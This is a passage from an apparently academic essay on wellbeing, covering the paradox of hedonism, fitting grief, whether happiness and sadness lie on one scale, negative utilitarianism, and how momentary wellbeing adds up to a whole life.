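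One patient is weak evidence, especially when doctors noticed her because she was so unusual. Someone with the same mutation who died in an accident at twenty would never have reached the clinic. Much of her history comes from her own recollection, and she has trouble with her memory. Her son has the same deletion without the common variant and is only partly insensitive to pain, so it is unclear how much each change contributes. Her score of zero on a depression questionnaire doesn't mean that she is never sad, because the questionnaire asks only about symptoms over the previous two weeks.

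### Trying to be happy

Another argument for keeping some unhappiness is that trying to get rid of it backfires. John Stuart Mill wrote in his *Autobiography*, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." He thought happy people have their minds on something else, such as other people's welfare or an art, and find happiness along the way. Henry Sidgwick named this the paradox of hedonism in *The Methods of Ethics*, but he did not think it made the pursuit of pleasure futile. He thought a sensible hedonist would put the goal out of sight much of the time.

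Bastian offers a psychological explanation, based on work by Jonathan Schooler. Someone training for a marathon is disappointed when she falls behind schedule, and the disappointment may make her train harder. But if her goal is to feel happy, the disappointment takes her further from it. Checking her progress therefore sets her back, which it would not do with most other goals.

In *Can seeking happiness make people unhappy?*, Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011) report two studies, both of women only. In the first, women who valued happiness more were less happy than other women, but only if their lives were not very stressful. In the second, the researchers led some women to value happiness more and then showed them a happy or a sad film. These women enjoyed the happy film less than a control group did, apparently because they were disappointed with how they felt. The sad film affected both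 groups similarly. These results would make sense if people blame themselves for not being happy only when they have nothing to be unhappy about. The second study is stronger evidence because the researchers changed how much the women valued happiness, but it measured reactions to a single film, so it doesn't show how valuing happiness affects people over their lives.

Valuing happiness can mean wanting it or worrying about whether one has enough of it. *Unpacking the pursuit of happiness* (Zerwas, Ford and colleagues, 2024) separated the two using questionnaires, daily diaries and follow-ups with 1,815 people in total. People who worried about their happiness had lower wellbeing, both at the time and later, but people who only regarded happiness as very important did not. The diaries suggested that this was because worriers felt bad about their own feelings during pleasant events. Unhappy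 people have more reason to worry about their happiness, so low wellbeing probably causes some of the worry, although the follow-ups make this less likely to be the whole explanation.

So the paradox of hedonism is mostly a warning against monitoring one's own happiness. It gives no reason to seek out sadness, and a friend or a government could try to make someone happier without asking her to check how she is doing. Following Mill's advice does lead to some sadness, however, because anyone who finds happiness in caring about other people will eventually lose someone she cares about.

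### Grief that fits

Some philosophers think that grief is worth having even if it does no good, because it fits what has happened. An emotion fits its object when the object really is the way the emotion represents it. Fear represents its object as dangerous, so it fits a charging bull but not a moth. Grief fits the death of a loved one because it represents the death as a terrible loss, which it is.

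An emotion can fit a situation without being useful. Fear may make a climber's hands shake and put her in more danger, but it still fits because the drop below her is dangerous. Similarly, a widower's grief may ruin his sleep and help nobody, yet still be the right response to his wife's death. Louis Menand's pill against mourning would spare him the bad nights, but it would also take away a response that his loss warrants.

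The argument still has to get from "his grief is fitting" to "it is good for him to feel it". An objective list theory allows that step if its list includes responding properly to a loss. But fit alone can't explain how much grief is worth having. The philosopher Berislav Marušić has pointed out that the death that gave someone a reason to grieve is just as real years later, when the grief has faded. On average, widows and widowers in the German survey were almost as satisfied eight years after the death as they had been before it. If fitting grief were always worth having, their recovery would be regrettable, and few people who love them would think so.

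A hedonist can accept that grief fits a loss and still deny that it benefits the mourner. A belief can be accurate without being good for the believer, and perhaps the same is true of emotions. The hedonist can also explain why we are uneasy about a man who feels nothing at his wife's funeral. In ordinary life, such a man probably didn't love her, and people who don't love anyone miss a great deal of happiness. Menand's pill leaves the man's love intact, but our habits of judgement persist even when a thought experiment removes their usual basis. Hedonists make the same reply to the experience machine.

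This reply is harder to accept from the mourner's point of view. Many bereaved people would refuse the pill even though they know they loved the person who died. Since they don't want their grief to stop, it may not count as suffering, even though it hurts. A hedonist has to say that these mourners are mistaken about what is good for them, but can add that grieving may honour the dead, or be admirable, without making the mourner's own life go better.

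## Whether happiness and suffering can be added into one figure

A widower may laugh at an old story about his wife at her funeral and go on grieving while he laughs. Someone who wants to maximise happiness minus suffering has to weigh the laughter against the grief. If happiness and sadness are separate scales, the widower can have a lot or a little of each, and a single figure for his wellbeing has to combine two measurements. There is nothing to combine if they are two ends of one scale, because he is then at a single point on it at any moment.

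If happiness and sadness are opposite ends of one scale, a person can't be at all happy until his sadness has gone. But if they are on separate scales, he may be very happy while he is still sad, so some sadness might reduce his happiness only a little, or not at all.

### What a single scale predicts

In the 1960s, the American social scientist Norman Bradburn asked people whether in the past few weeks they had ever felt pleased about accomplishing something, or so restless that they couldn't sit long in a chair. He counted the pleasant and unpleasant feelings separately and found that the two counts were almost unrelated, so someone who reported many good feelings was about as likely as anyone else to report many bad ones. By the 1990s, the dominant view in psychology was that pleasant and unpleasant feelings are largely independent.

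Russell and Carroll (1999), in *On the bipolarity of positive and negative affect*, argued that if happiness and sadness are opposites, the correlation to expect between them depends on how the researcher asks about them. A correlation measures how closely two scores go together, from −1 (one always falls in step as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to +1. Many researchers had been testing the wrong prediction, because they assumed that opposites must correlate at −1.

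Let *x* be a person's position on a single scale from sad to happy, with 0 as neutral. If people rate themselves from "very sad" to "very happy", their happiness is *x*, their sadness is *−x*, and the correlation is −1. If the researcher instead asks separately how happy and how sad they are, with each scale starting at "not at all", a person at *x* = 2 reports a happiness of 2 and a sadness of 0, and a person at *x* = −3 reports a happiness of 0 and a sadness of 3. On a graph, these answers form an L rather than a straight line.

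Russell and Carroll's *The Phoenix of Bipolarity* (1999), a reply to critics, gives the correlation in this case as −0.467. Readers can check this figure by assuming that *x* follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

1. The average happiness score is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and so is the average sadness score.
2. The average squared happiness score is 0.5. Subtracting 0.399² gives a variance of about 0.341, and sadness has the same variance.
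3. One of the two scores is always zero, so their product is always zero. Their covariance is therefore 0 − 0.399², or about −0.159.
4. The correlation is −0.159 ÷ 0.341, or about −0.467.

If happiness and suffering lie on a single scale, the expected correlation between their scores without random error is −0.467, which can look like evidence for two partly separate scales. Careless answers and other random errors push the correlation closer to zero. If 70% of the variation in each score is real and the rest is noise, the expected correlation is 0.7 × −0.467, or about −0.33.

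### How time span and wording change the correlation

Bradburn asked about several weeks, which is long enough to feel both good and bad without ever feeling both at once. Suppose Anna's mood alternates daily between +8 and −8, while Ben's alternates between +2 and −2. Averaged over all days, Anna's happiness and sadness are both 4, and Ben's are both 1. If everybody were like Anna or Ben, the happiest people would also be the saddest, although nobody would ever have mixed feelings. Russell and Carroll point out that once researchers average over time, any correlation between happiness and sadness is compatible with a single scale.

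Wording matters because feelings differ in energy as well as pleasantness. The psychologists David Watson and Auke Tellegen helped develop a widely used questionnaire that scores "positive affect" and "negative affect" separately. They used "positive affect" to mean pleasant, energetic states such as enthusiasm, but not serenity or even happiness. "Negative affect" meant unpleasant, energetic states such as nervousness, but not melancholy.

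Enthusiasm and nervousness can be uncorrelated even if pleasant and unpleasant feelings are perfect opposites. If *x* is pleasantness and *y* is energy, enthusiasm is roughly *x + y* and nervousness is roughly *−x + y*. The covariance of these sums is the variance of *y* minus the variance of *x*, which is zero when *x* and *y* vary equally. Feldman Barrett and Russell (1998), in *Independence and Bipolarity in the Structure of Current Affect*, had already used energy, measurement error and word choice to reconcile the view that pleasant and unpleasant feelings are independent with the view that they are opposites. Watson and Tellegen largely agreed, and *There is no happiness in positive affect* quotes them calling much of the dispute a "pseudocontroversy".

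People can also misread the answer scale. Carroll and Russell gave participants a seven-point scale from "not happy" to "happy" and asked them to label the points in between. Everybody put a negative word such as "sad" on the lowest unlabelled point, and most put neutral near the middle. Someone who circles 2 on such a scale may mean she is sad, but a researcher could easily read it as a little happiness.

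The correlation between ratings of happiness and sadness can change a lot even within one experiment. In *Lost or fond?*, it was −0.19 before a sad film clip and −0.48 after participants had reflected on a memory. It also differs between cultures. *Feeling Happy and Sad at the Same Time?* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2016) reviews studies that found a strong negative correlation among Americans but a positive one among Chinese and Japanese people. A common explanation is that East Asian traditions treat joy and sorrow as parts of each other. But people in different cultures may also use the answer scales differently, so these correlations alone don't show that more people in China feel happy and sad at the same moment.

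### Happy and sad at the same moment

The better test is whether anyone feels happy and sad at once, since nobody should if there is only one scale. Carroll and Russell tried to remove the ambiguity by first asking people whether they felt happy, and asking how happy only if they said yes. They did the same for sadness. Only 11% said yes to both, and inattention might account for that many.

Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001), in *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, asked people the same kind of question in situations that seemed likely to produce mixed feelings. They surveyed 177 cinemagoers before or after *Life Is Beautiful*, a comedy about a father protecting his son in a concentration camp. They also surveyed 192 first-year students, some as they moved out of their dormitories and others on a typical day, and 115 students on graduation day or an ordinary day in July.

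| Occasion | Felt both happy and sad on the ordinary occasion | Felt both on the emotional occasion |
|---|---|---|
| *Life Is Beautiful* (before and after) | 10% | 44% |
| Moving out of a dormitory | 16% | 54% |
| Graduation day | 20% | 50% |

People did not say yes more often to other opposites, such as calm and tense, as they should have if emotional occasions simply made them more inclined to say yes. Still, the happy and sad questions were several lines apart, so a graduate might have felt happy while answering one and sad while answering the other. Larsen and colleagues mention an experiment in which rats that tasted a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine rapidly alternated between signs of liking and disgust. Perhaps mixed feelings in people alternate too.

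To deal with this problem, Larsen later asked people watching *Life Is Beautiful* to hold down one button whenever they felt happy and another whenever they felt sad. TODAY reports that about half pressed both at once. This is better evidence because the two reports overlap in time, though someone whose feelings switched every second might also hold both buttons down.

Berrios, Totterdell and Kellett (2015), in *Eliciting mixed emotions*, combined 63 experiments with 7,157 participants. On average, films, music and other methods raised mixed emotions by 0.77 standard deviations compared with control conditions. Correcting for unpublished negative results reduced this to 0.53, still a moderate effect. The results were similar across pairs of emotions, including happiness with sadness and disgust with amusement.

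Most of these experiments measured mixed emotions without buttons, many by taking the lower of two ratings, so someone who rated her happiness at 4 and her sadness at 2 scored 2. In the eight that measured both feelings continuously, effects ranged widely, from 0.14 to 2.39. Berrios and colleagues conclude that mixed emotions are real but leave open whether people feel both emotions together or switch quickly between them.

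A single scale describes most moments well but probably not all of them. On ordinary days, at least 80% of the people Larsen and colleagues surveyed did not feel both happy and sad. In *The Relationship between Positive Affect and Negative Affect* (2023), a post on Replication Index, a former emotion researcher calls the question unresolved. He thinks pleasure and displeasure are neither opposite ends of one dimension nor independent.

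Mixed feelings might also be good for people, which would be another reason to keep some sadness. For *Mixed Emotional Experience Is Associated with and Precedes Improvements in Psychological Well-Being*, Adler and Hershfield (2012) collected 518 written accounts from 47 adults in psychotherapy. Patients whose accounts began to include happiness alongside sadness tended to improve afterwards. However, the study was observational, and patients who were already starting to recover would naturally begin to mention happiness while they still had plenty to be sad about. *Direct versus indirect measures of mixed emotions in predictive models* reports that earlier studies linked mixed emotions to lower wellbeing in daily life but to higher wellbeing in particular situations, such as graduation.

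### Putting a weight on suffering

Psychology can't settle how much suffering should count against happiness. Net wellbeing can be written as

*W = P − λN*

where *P* is the amount of happiness in a life, *N* is the amount of suffering, and *λ* (lambda) is the weight on suffering. When *λ* is 1, a unit of suffering cancels a unit of happiness. When it is 3, cancelling one unit of suffering takes three units of happiness.

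Life A has 60 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and life B has 75 and 18.

| Weight on suffering (*λ*) | Life A | Life B | Better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 − 10 = 50 | 75 − 18 = 57 | B |
| 1.875 | 60 − 18.75 = 41.25 | 75 − 33.75 = 41.25 | Neither |
| 3 | 60 − 30 = 30 | 75 − 54 = 21 | A |

Life B has 15 more units of happiness and 8 more units of suffering, so it is better when 15 is greater than 8*λ*, or when *λ* is below 1.875. Two people could agree on how both lives feel and still disagree about which to choose, because they give *λ* different values.

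This remains true if every feeling lies on a single scale. Someone whose mood is +5, −2 and +3 on three days has 8 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, if −2 is bad enough to count as suffering. If suffering has a weight of 1, her net wellbeing is 6, the same as the sum of her moods. If it has a weight of 3, her net wellbeing is 2, which a researcher who recorded only the sum could not work out.

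The weight also means nothing until we say how large a unit of suffering is. If we used units half the size, life A would have 20 units of suffering and life B would have 36. The two lives would then tie at a weight of 0.9375, though nothing about them had changed.

We can use a person's choices to measure pain and pleasure in the same units. If a woman is only just willing to accept a certain pain for a certain pleasure, we can call the two equal in size. Pain then has a weight of 1 relative to pleasure in her trade-offs by definition, and anyone who uses a higher weight for her is overruling her. We can also measure both by intensity, perhaps by counting the just-noticeable steps between each feeling and neutral. This method doesn't determine the weight, but it assumes that a step of pain is as large as a step of pleasure, which is hard to check.

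Larsen and colleagues' study of graduating students shows how much depends on such choices. On scales from 0 to 7, the graduates rated their happiness at 5.08 on average and their sadness at 2.07, while students on an ordinary day in July averaged 4.27 and 0.83. Subtracting sadness from happiness gives 3.01 for the graduates and 3.44 for the others, so graduation day comes out worse than the ordinary day. That may be right, but a 2 for sadness may not be as bad as a 2 for happiness is good, and many graduates probably didn't want their sadness to stop. If their sadness wasn't suffering, it doesn't belong in *N*, and graduation day comes out better.

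### Equal weight or extra weight

Henry Sidgwick defined the greatest happiness as the largest surplus of pleasure over pain, with each pain balancing an equal amount of pleasure. This view fits many ordinary decisions. People run marathons, eat painfully hot curries and fall in love again after a divorce, apparently because they expect the pleasure to be worth the pain.

Most people would refuse an hour of the worst torture followed by an hour of the greatest pleasure they could feel. This refusal supports giving extra weight to suffering only if the two experiences are equally intense, which we can't judge well by imagining them. If the torture contained 1,000 units of suffering and the pleasure only 100 units of happiness, a symmetrist, who gives a unit of each equal weight, would refuse too.

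The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld argues in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999) that we have a stronger duty to relieve suffering than to promote happiness. The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues in *Asymmetries in Value* (2010) that a pain is a greater evil than an equally intense pleasure is a good. These claims differ because Mayerfeld's is about what we ought to do, and someone could accept it while thinking that pleasure and pain are equally important in her own life. For example, we may have a duty to help a stranger with a broken leg but no duty to give a contented stranger a treat.

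A fixed weight can't capture everything that supporters of asymmetry believe. It treats 18 units of suffering the same whether they come from hundreds of mild headaches or one night of agony. Someone who thinks agony is especially bad needs a weight that rises with intensity, for example 1 for a headache and 10 for a severe burn. To apply it, we would need to know how intense life B's suffering was at different times, as well as the total.

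### When no happiness is enough

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper rejected the idea that pain is negative pleasure and can be traded against pleasure on one scale. He thought suffering calls directly for help, but that there is no similar call to make a contented person happier. He proposed aiming for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. Philosophers call views of this kind negative utilitarianism.

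- On the absolute version, only suffering counts, so *W = −N*.
- On the lexical version, happiness counts too, but only to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering.
- On the threshold version, happiness can outweigh mild suffering, but no amount of it can outweigh suffering beyond a certain severity.

The first two versions favour life A because it has less suffering. The third favours A if some of the extra suffering in life B passes the threshold; otherwise, the choice depends on the usual weighing. No fixed weight can represent the lexical version, because whatever number we choose for *λ*, a large enough amount of happiness will exceed *λN*.

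Schopenhauer went further than Popper and concluded that the world should not exist. In a passage that Bather Woods quotes, Schopenhauer says it is beside the point whether the world contains more good or more evil. He argued that the happiness of thousands would not undo one person's tortured death, and that his own present wellbeing did not undo his earlier suffering. He held that his conclusion would stand even if there were a hundred times less evil in the world.

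On Simmons's reading of the argument, one person's happiness can't make up for another's suffering, and later happiness can't make up for earlier suffering in the same life. The conclusion that nothing is ever compensated also relies on the premise that people never enjoy a good while they suffer an evil. If someone with mixed emotions, such as a graduate, really can feel happy and sad at once, this version of the argument leaves room for compensation.

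The argument also seems to work equally well in reverse. An illness doesn't undo an earlier holiday any more than a holiday undoes an earlier illness. If failing to undo something means failing to compensate for it, then suffering can never cancel happiness, and we could just as well conclude that one happy afternoon makes the world worth having. Besides, compensation isn't usually meant to undo the harm, as when a court awards a man money for a broken leg.

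Bather Woods offers another reading, based on Schopenhauer's financial language. The German word for "cancelled out" in the passage also means "repaid". A thief who stops stealing and returns the goods still owes society something more, such as a fine. If happiness is only the end of suffering, as Schopenhauer believed, it is like the end of the theft, and it offers nothing more to repay the suffering. This explains why suffering can cancel happiness but not the reverse. However, this explanation depends on happiness being only relief, and pleasures such as an unexpected smell of bread count against that. Bather Woods also mentions Heidegger's objection that life is not a business.

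### The weapon and the pinprick

R. N. Smart replied to Popper in *Negative Utilitarianism* (*Mind*, 1958). He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would prevent all the suffering that will certainly occur if people live on, so it seems a negative utilitarian must say that the ruler should use it, a conclusion almost everyone finds monstrous.

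A high fixed weight on suffering has a similar implication. Life A has six times as much happiness as suffering, so any weight above 6 makes its net wellbeing negative, and the formula rates it as worse than no life at all. For life B, the threshold is about 4.2. With a weight of 1, only lives with more suffering than happiness have negative net wellbeing.

The objection applies less to Popper than the name "negative utilitarianism" suggests. He proposed reducing suffering mainly as a guide for public policy, alongside tolerance and resistance to tyranny, and a government that follows all three principles has good reasons not to kill its citizens.

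David Pearce, who does consider himself a negative utilitarian, thinks that re-engineering living things is a far more realistic way to end suffering than destroying them. He may be right in practice, since any real attempt to destroy the world would probably cause enormous suffering and fail. But Smart stipulated that the weapon works painlessly, so Pearce's point doesn't answer the objection in principle.

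The philosopher Simon Knutsson gives a different reply in *The World Destruction Argument* (2019). He argues that ordinary utilitarians face a similar problem, because their theory would require them to kill everyone painlessly if they could replace the dead with happier beings. This seems right, but it doesn't make Smart's conclusion easier to accept, and it may be a reason to reject any theory on which only totals matter. Someone could believe both that no happiness outweighs the worst suffering and that killing people without their consent is wrong. She would then have to explain why such killing is wrong even when it would reduce suffering.

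Toby Ord's essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) raises further problems, one of which is that the theory can recommend outcomes that are worse for everyone. If ten billion people could each have either a wonderful life with a single pinprick in it or a dull life with no pain, all of them would choose the wonderful life. The absolute and lexical versions of the theory favour the dull life if a pinprick counts as suffering.

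A defender can move to the threshold version and say that a pinprick is too mild to count. Or she can deny, as tranquilists such as Gloor do, that the dull lives are worse, as long as they contain no cravings. That reply is consistent, but it will persuade few people who don't already accept tranquilism.

Ord objects to the threshold version on grounds of continuity. If the threshold is at 9 on a ten-point scale of pain, no amount of happiness could justify one minute of pain at 9, but enough happiness could justify a million years of pain at 8.9. It is hard to believe that such a small difference in pain matters so much.

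Defenders often answer that the threshold is vague, like the point at which a man becomes bald. Vagueness removes the sharp line, but the value of avoiding pain still has to rise enormously over a small range. A more promising answer is that something changes in kind when pain becomes unbearable. The writer Brian Tomasik has discussed placing the threshold at the point where the sufferer would no longer agree to go on for any reward. This fits some cases of torture well. But a woman may think before labour that the pain will be worth it, beg for it to stop while it lasts, and say a week later that it was worth it. A defender has to explain why her judgement during the pain counts for more than her judgements before and after. During the pain, she may know best how bad it is, but she is also least able to think about anything else.

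### Whose suffering, and whose happiness

The woman in labour bears the pain and may later enjoy life with her child, but the formula gives the same total when the benefits go to somebody else. Suppose one person has all the happiness in life B and another has all the suffering. With a weight of 1, the total is still 75 − 18 = 57, but the second person has no happiness to offset her 18 units of suffering. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians ignore the fact that people are separate when they extend one person's way of choosing to a whole society. Popper, too, thought it especially wrong to let one person's pleasure outweigh another's pain.

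A higher weight on suffering doesn't solve this problem. In Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973), the happiness of a whole city depends on keeping one child in misery in a basement. Suppose the child suffers 100 units a day and each citizen gains 1. If suffering and happiness count equally, the arrangement increases net wellbeing when the city has more than 100 citizens. Counting suffering 50 times as much raises that threshold to 5,000, but under any fixed weight the arrangement still increases net wellbeing if the city is big enough.

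The same worry arises when only suffering is involved. A doctor who spares one patient 15 units of suffering by causing another patient 8 reduces the total, whatever weight *λ* she gives suffering, because 15*λ* is always greater than 8*λ*. Many people would still object if the second patient had not agreed. So the objection to trading between people is about who suffers, and someone can accept it while thinking that happiness and suffering matter equally within one life.

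Consent explains only part of the difference. Adults can agree to the pain of running a marathon, but a crying three-year-old whose father takes her to her first swimming lesson hasn't really agreed to the distress. Most people think it's fine for him to take her if she is likely to enjoy swimming later. They would think much less of him if she was going to hate it for years and he took her only because the other children found her crying funny.

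## Momentary wellbeing and the wellbeing of a whole life

When a girl cries at her first swimming lesson, her father has to decide whether years of pleasure later are worth a bad hour now. If she comes to enjoy swimming, she will be the one who benefits from her distress. Weighing near effects against distant ones is different from asking whether a good life is just a life with many good moments, because someone could care equally about every year of her life and still think it better to end well than to begin well. People often confuse the two questions.

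### The art of measurement

In Plato's *Protagoras* (1924 translation), Socrates asks why people call some pleasures bad. He expects them to say that too much food and drink leads to illness and poverty, not that the enjoyment itself is bad. Likewise, they call surgery, fasting and military service good, though all three are painful, because they lead to health, safety or wealth. Socrates thinks that, if pressed, people would give no reason for these judgments except more pleasure or less pain in the end.

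A hedonist can therefore choose pain now for the sake of more pleasure later. Suppose an operation would give a woman −10 units of pleasure this month and +4 in each of the next three, and without it she would have 0 every month. The operation brings her total to 2, so on this view she should have it, even though it makes this month far worse. But the pain itself does not make her life better. If an anaesthetic could remove it, her total would rise to 12.

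Many people would put the operation off. Socrates' explanation is that they misjudge the size of pleasures and pains far in the future, which look smaller than they are, just as a tree looks smaller from a distance. He thinks an "art of measurement", a skill of weighing pleasures and pains against each other, would protect us from such errors. O'Reilly's *Planning for Pleasure* (2019) argues that the errors in this passage come from distance in time and not from pleasure itself. If that is right, a hedonist can keep pleasure as her goal and correct for the distance.

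However, measuring pleasures and pains only helps people who misjudge their size. Someone may know that tomorrow's hangover will outweigh the pleasure of drinking tonight, and still care more about tonight.

### Equal concern for every part of life

Sidgwick states in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907) that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now", a principle philosophers call temporal neutrality. Under this principle, a person may prefer a present pleasure because it is more certain, or a later one because they will be better able to enjoy it, but may not care less about a pleasure merely because it comes later. The principle doesn't depend on hedonism, since someone who thinks knowledge is good for her can also care equally about knowing things at thirty and at sixty.

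The woman who needs the operation would break this principle if she discounted her future pleasure. With a discount factor of 0.9 a month, the operation is worth −10 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.81 + 4 × 0.729, or about −0.24, so she would refuse it. Economists have good reason to discount money, because £100 today can earn interest. But Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, quotes the philosopher John Broome's observation that we can consistently discount goods we buy and sell without discounting wellbeing.

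Greene illustrates the main positions with an experiment in which you choose between one cookie now and two tomorrow. You take the one now, mostly because it comes sooner. But when the choice is between one cookie in seven days and two in eight, you wait for the two.

- A temporal neutralist thinks your first choice was already irrational, because you gave up pleasure for an arbitrary reason.
- Social scientists usually allow you to discount, but only at a constant rate. If one cookie now beats two tomorrow, your daily factor must be below 0.5, and then one cookie in seven days should also beat two in eight.
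- A permissivist, such as the philosopher Craig Callender, sees nothing irrational in either choice. You gave up some pleasure to have it sooner, and you may change your mind next week.

Greene is a neutralist but thinks Callender's argument is stronger than the social scientists'. If different people may discount at different rates, it is hard to see why one person must always discount at the same rate.

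In *Should We Delay Gratification?*, the philosopher Dorsey makes the best case for permitting people to favour the near future, without sharing that preference. Dorsey points out that most of us think we may do more for our own children than for strangers, because we are closer to them. A person may also be closer to herself next year than to herself at seventy, when she may have given up the projects she now cares about. If closeness can justify favouring a child, perhaps it can justify favouring next year.

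David Brink replies that a person who makes a sacrifice for her own future will be compensated, unlike someone we sacrifice for a stranger. Dorsey answers that this assumes what it should prove. To someone who prefers nearer benefits, a later benefit counts for less, so one equal to her sacrifice doesn't fully compensate her. Dorsey still believes in neutrality, but thinks its defenders need another argument.

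Dorsey's objection to Brink seems right, but the argument from closeness has limits. It might excuse a young woman who saves too little for her old age. It is a much weaker excuse for everyday impatience, which is mostly about days or weeks. Someone who takes one cookie today instead of two tomorrow will have the same friends and projects tomorrow.

### Adding up the moments

Even a person who follows Sidgwick has to decide how the parts of a life combine. The simplest answer is the additive view, on which lifetime wellbeing is the sum of momentary wellbeing:

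*L = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ*

Here *L* is how well the whole life goes and each *w* is how well one moment or period of it goes. If we plot someone's wellbeing against her age, *L* is the area between the curve and zero, with any area below zero subtracted. The best-known defenders of the view, such as Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley, are hedonists.

David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) contains a well-known argument against the view that the wellbeing of a life is the sum of its momentary wellbeing. Velleman compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, then improves until it ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then gets worse until it ends in misery. Both contain the same amount of momentary wellbeing, with one person's retirement exactly as good as the other's childhood. Velleman thinks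 most people would judge the improving life to be better for the person who lives it.

With four periods of equal length, the two lives might look like this.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Sum | Sum with a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising life | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 | 16.3 |
| Falling life | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 18.1 |

On the additive view, the two lives are equally good. Discounting later wellbeing gives the falling life a higher value, because its best years come first, whereas Velleman judges the rising life to be better. So someone can reject the additive view without being biased towards the near future.

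The ranking that discounting gives also depends on when in a life we apply it. Halfway through, the rising life has 6 + 8 × 0.9 = 13.2 still to come and the falling life has 4 + 2 × 0.9 = 5.8, so a discounter who preferred the falling life at the start would now prefer the remainder of the rising one. Velleman's judgement is about the order of events within a life, which doesn't change as the person ages.

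Saad also considers order but reaches the opposite conclusion, that other things equal we should prefer good events to happen earlier and bad events later. He relies on the "growing block" theory of time, which holds that the past and present exist but the future does not yet. He argues that we should take this theory at least somewhat seriously, and that even a small chance that it is true gives us a reason to favour earlier goods. A small reason can break a tie between two lives with equal sums, but anyone who thinks Velleman may be right also has a reason to prefer the opposite order, which may well be stronger.

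### Timing or story

Some philosophers explain the appeal of the rising life by giving more weight to certain ages. Michael Slote thinks that what happens in a person's prime matters most and that childhood matters rather little. If we count the third period double, the rising life scores 26 and the falling life 24. If we count the second period double, the falling life scores two points higher, so the ranking depends on when we think the prime of life is.

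Velleman thinks the value of an event depends partly on its place in the story of a life, rather than on its timing. A politician who was offered ten years of success and told nothing else might not care whether they came in his thirties or his fifties. He would care if he knew that the later success would come at the end of a long struggle and the earlier one just before a collapse. If he wins an election after years of effort, the victory shows that the effort was worthwhile. A lottery win that lets him retire might make him just as happy, but it would make those years look pointless.

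Velleman's view goes further than Slote's weighting. Suppose two people each have ten bad years of marriage followed by happy ones, but one works through the trouble with her husband, while the other divorces and is just as happy with someone new. If we score both lives 2, 2, 8, 8, every formula that uses only the scores and their order must give them the same value. Velleman thinks the first life may be better because its bad years laid the foundation for what followed rather than being wasted. If he's right, no such formula can correctly measure the value of a whole life.

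Velleman doesn't insist that these judgements are true. He thinks it is enough that they are reasonable, because the additive view would rule them out from the start. But a defender of the additive view can reply that reasonable people may be wrong to reject it, so Velleman seems to need at least one of his judgements to be correct.

Velleman also argues that the additive view treats a happy childhood like money in the bank. If a life has four periods, each scored from 0 to 10, a first period of 8 guarantees a total of at least 8, and a first period of 2 caps the total at 32. Velleman says that nobody reads the opening chapters of a biography and thinks that its subject is already "fifteen years to the good". That may be true of readers, who want to know what happens next. But parents whose daughter dies at fifteen often do take comfort in her having had fifteen good years, and they don't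 seem mistaken to do so.

### How the additive view can answer

A defender of the additive view may suspect that we don't really imagine equal sums. In ordinary life, a person whose circumstances are improving has hope and, later, satisfaction at what she overcame, while a person in decline has regrets and disappointed expectations. The scores are supposed to include these feelings already, but we may count them again when we picture the two lives.

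Velleman replies that when people are asked why they prefer the rising life, they say that it is better for a life to improve than to get worse, not that old people feel joy and misery more intensely than children. This is some evidence for his view, but people are not always good at explaining their own intuitions, and a habit of preferring improvement would be useful even to someone who cared only about totals.

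Daily Philosophy's *Happy Endings* gives the hedonist's suggestion that we may also be mistakenly comparing only the second halves of the lives. In the example above, that means comparing 14 with 6, which makes the rising life look better. Dorsey mentions that people commonly care more about future goods than past ones, which would make this mistake natural for anyone who imagines herself in the middle of each life. People who look back on an experience also tend to give its ending extra weight, which would favour the rising life for a different reason.

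Another reply grants that the rising life makes a better story but denies that it is better for the person living it, who has to endure the hardship that readers enjoy seeing overcome. Velleman says he means a better life, not a more entertaining one. Suppose a woman loses all memory of her unhappy youth and enjoys a pleasant old age, unaware that she overcame anything. If the order of events still makes her life better, the value of that order can't lie in anything she feels about it. An objective list theorist might accept that, but a hedonist won't, so the dispute about the shape of a life is partly the old dispute about whether only feelings count.

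Another option is to keep adding up the moments but score them differently. *A new well-being atomism* (2022) defends the view that a life's value depends solely on the value of its moments, against the objection that this ignores relationships between them. For example, one could say that a happy evening in a marriage that survived ten bad years is itself worth more than an equally pleasant evening in a new one. The two marriages might then score 2, 2, 9, 9 and 2, 2, 8, 8, and adding up the scores would give Velleman's answer. But we could no longer tell how well someone is doing on a given evening by looking only at that evening.

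Velleman assumes that a cow can't think of itself as lasting through time, so it can't care how its life goes as a whole. He infers that a cow has momentary wellbeing but no lifetime wellbeing, and that death does it no harm. The same reasoning implies that a month of pain is no worse for a cow than a day of it, except that more of its moments are bad. That is hard to believe, which suggests that moments can add up for a creature even if it can't think about the total.

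### Whether momentary wellbeing exists

Ben Bramble argues in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being* (2018) that nobody has momentary wellbeing and that lifetime wellbeing is the only real kind, which is the opposite of Velleman's view of the cow. Bramble's argument has two premises.

1. Real wellbeing matters in itself. It can make the world better and give us reasons to act. A newly serviced car may be "doing well", but this is only a metaphor, because the car's condition doesn't matter for the car's own sake.
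2. Only lifetime wellbeing matters in itself.
3. So only lifetime wellbeing is real wellbeing.

Most of Bramble's argument defends the second premise. Bramble imagines a parent standing over a newborn daughter's crib, hoping that things will go as well as possible for her. The parent wants her to have a happy childhood because it would be part of a good life. It would be odd to count the happy childhood twice, once for its contribution to her life and again for being good for her as a child.

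Bramble also considers misfortunes that don't make a person's life worse as a whole because later events fully redeem them. He thinks we should not regret or dread them. Similarly, he doubts that you have any reason to rewatch a favourite sitcom yet again if the enjoyment adds nothing to your life.

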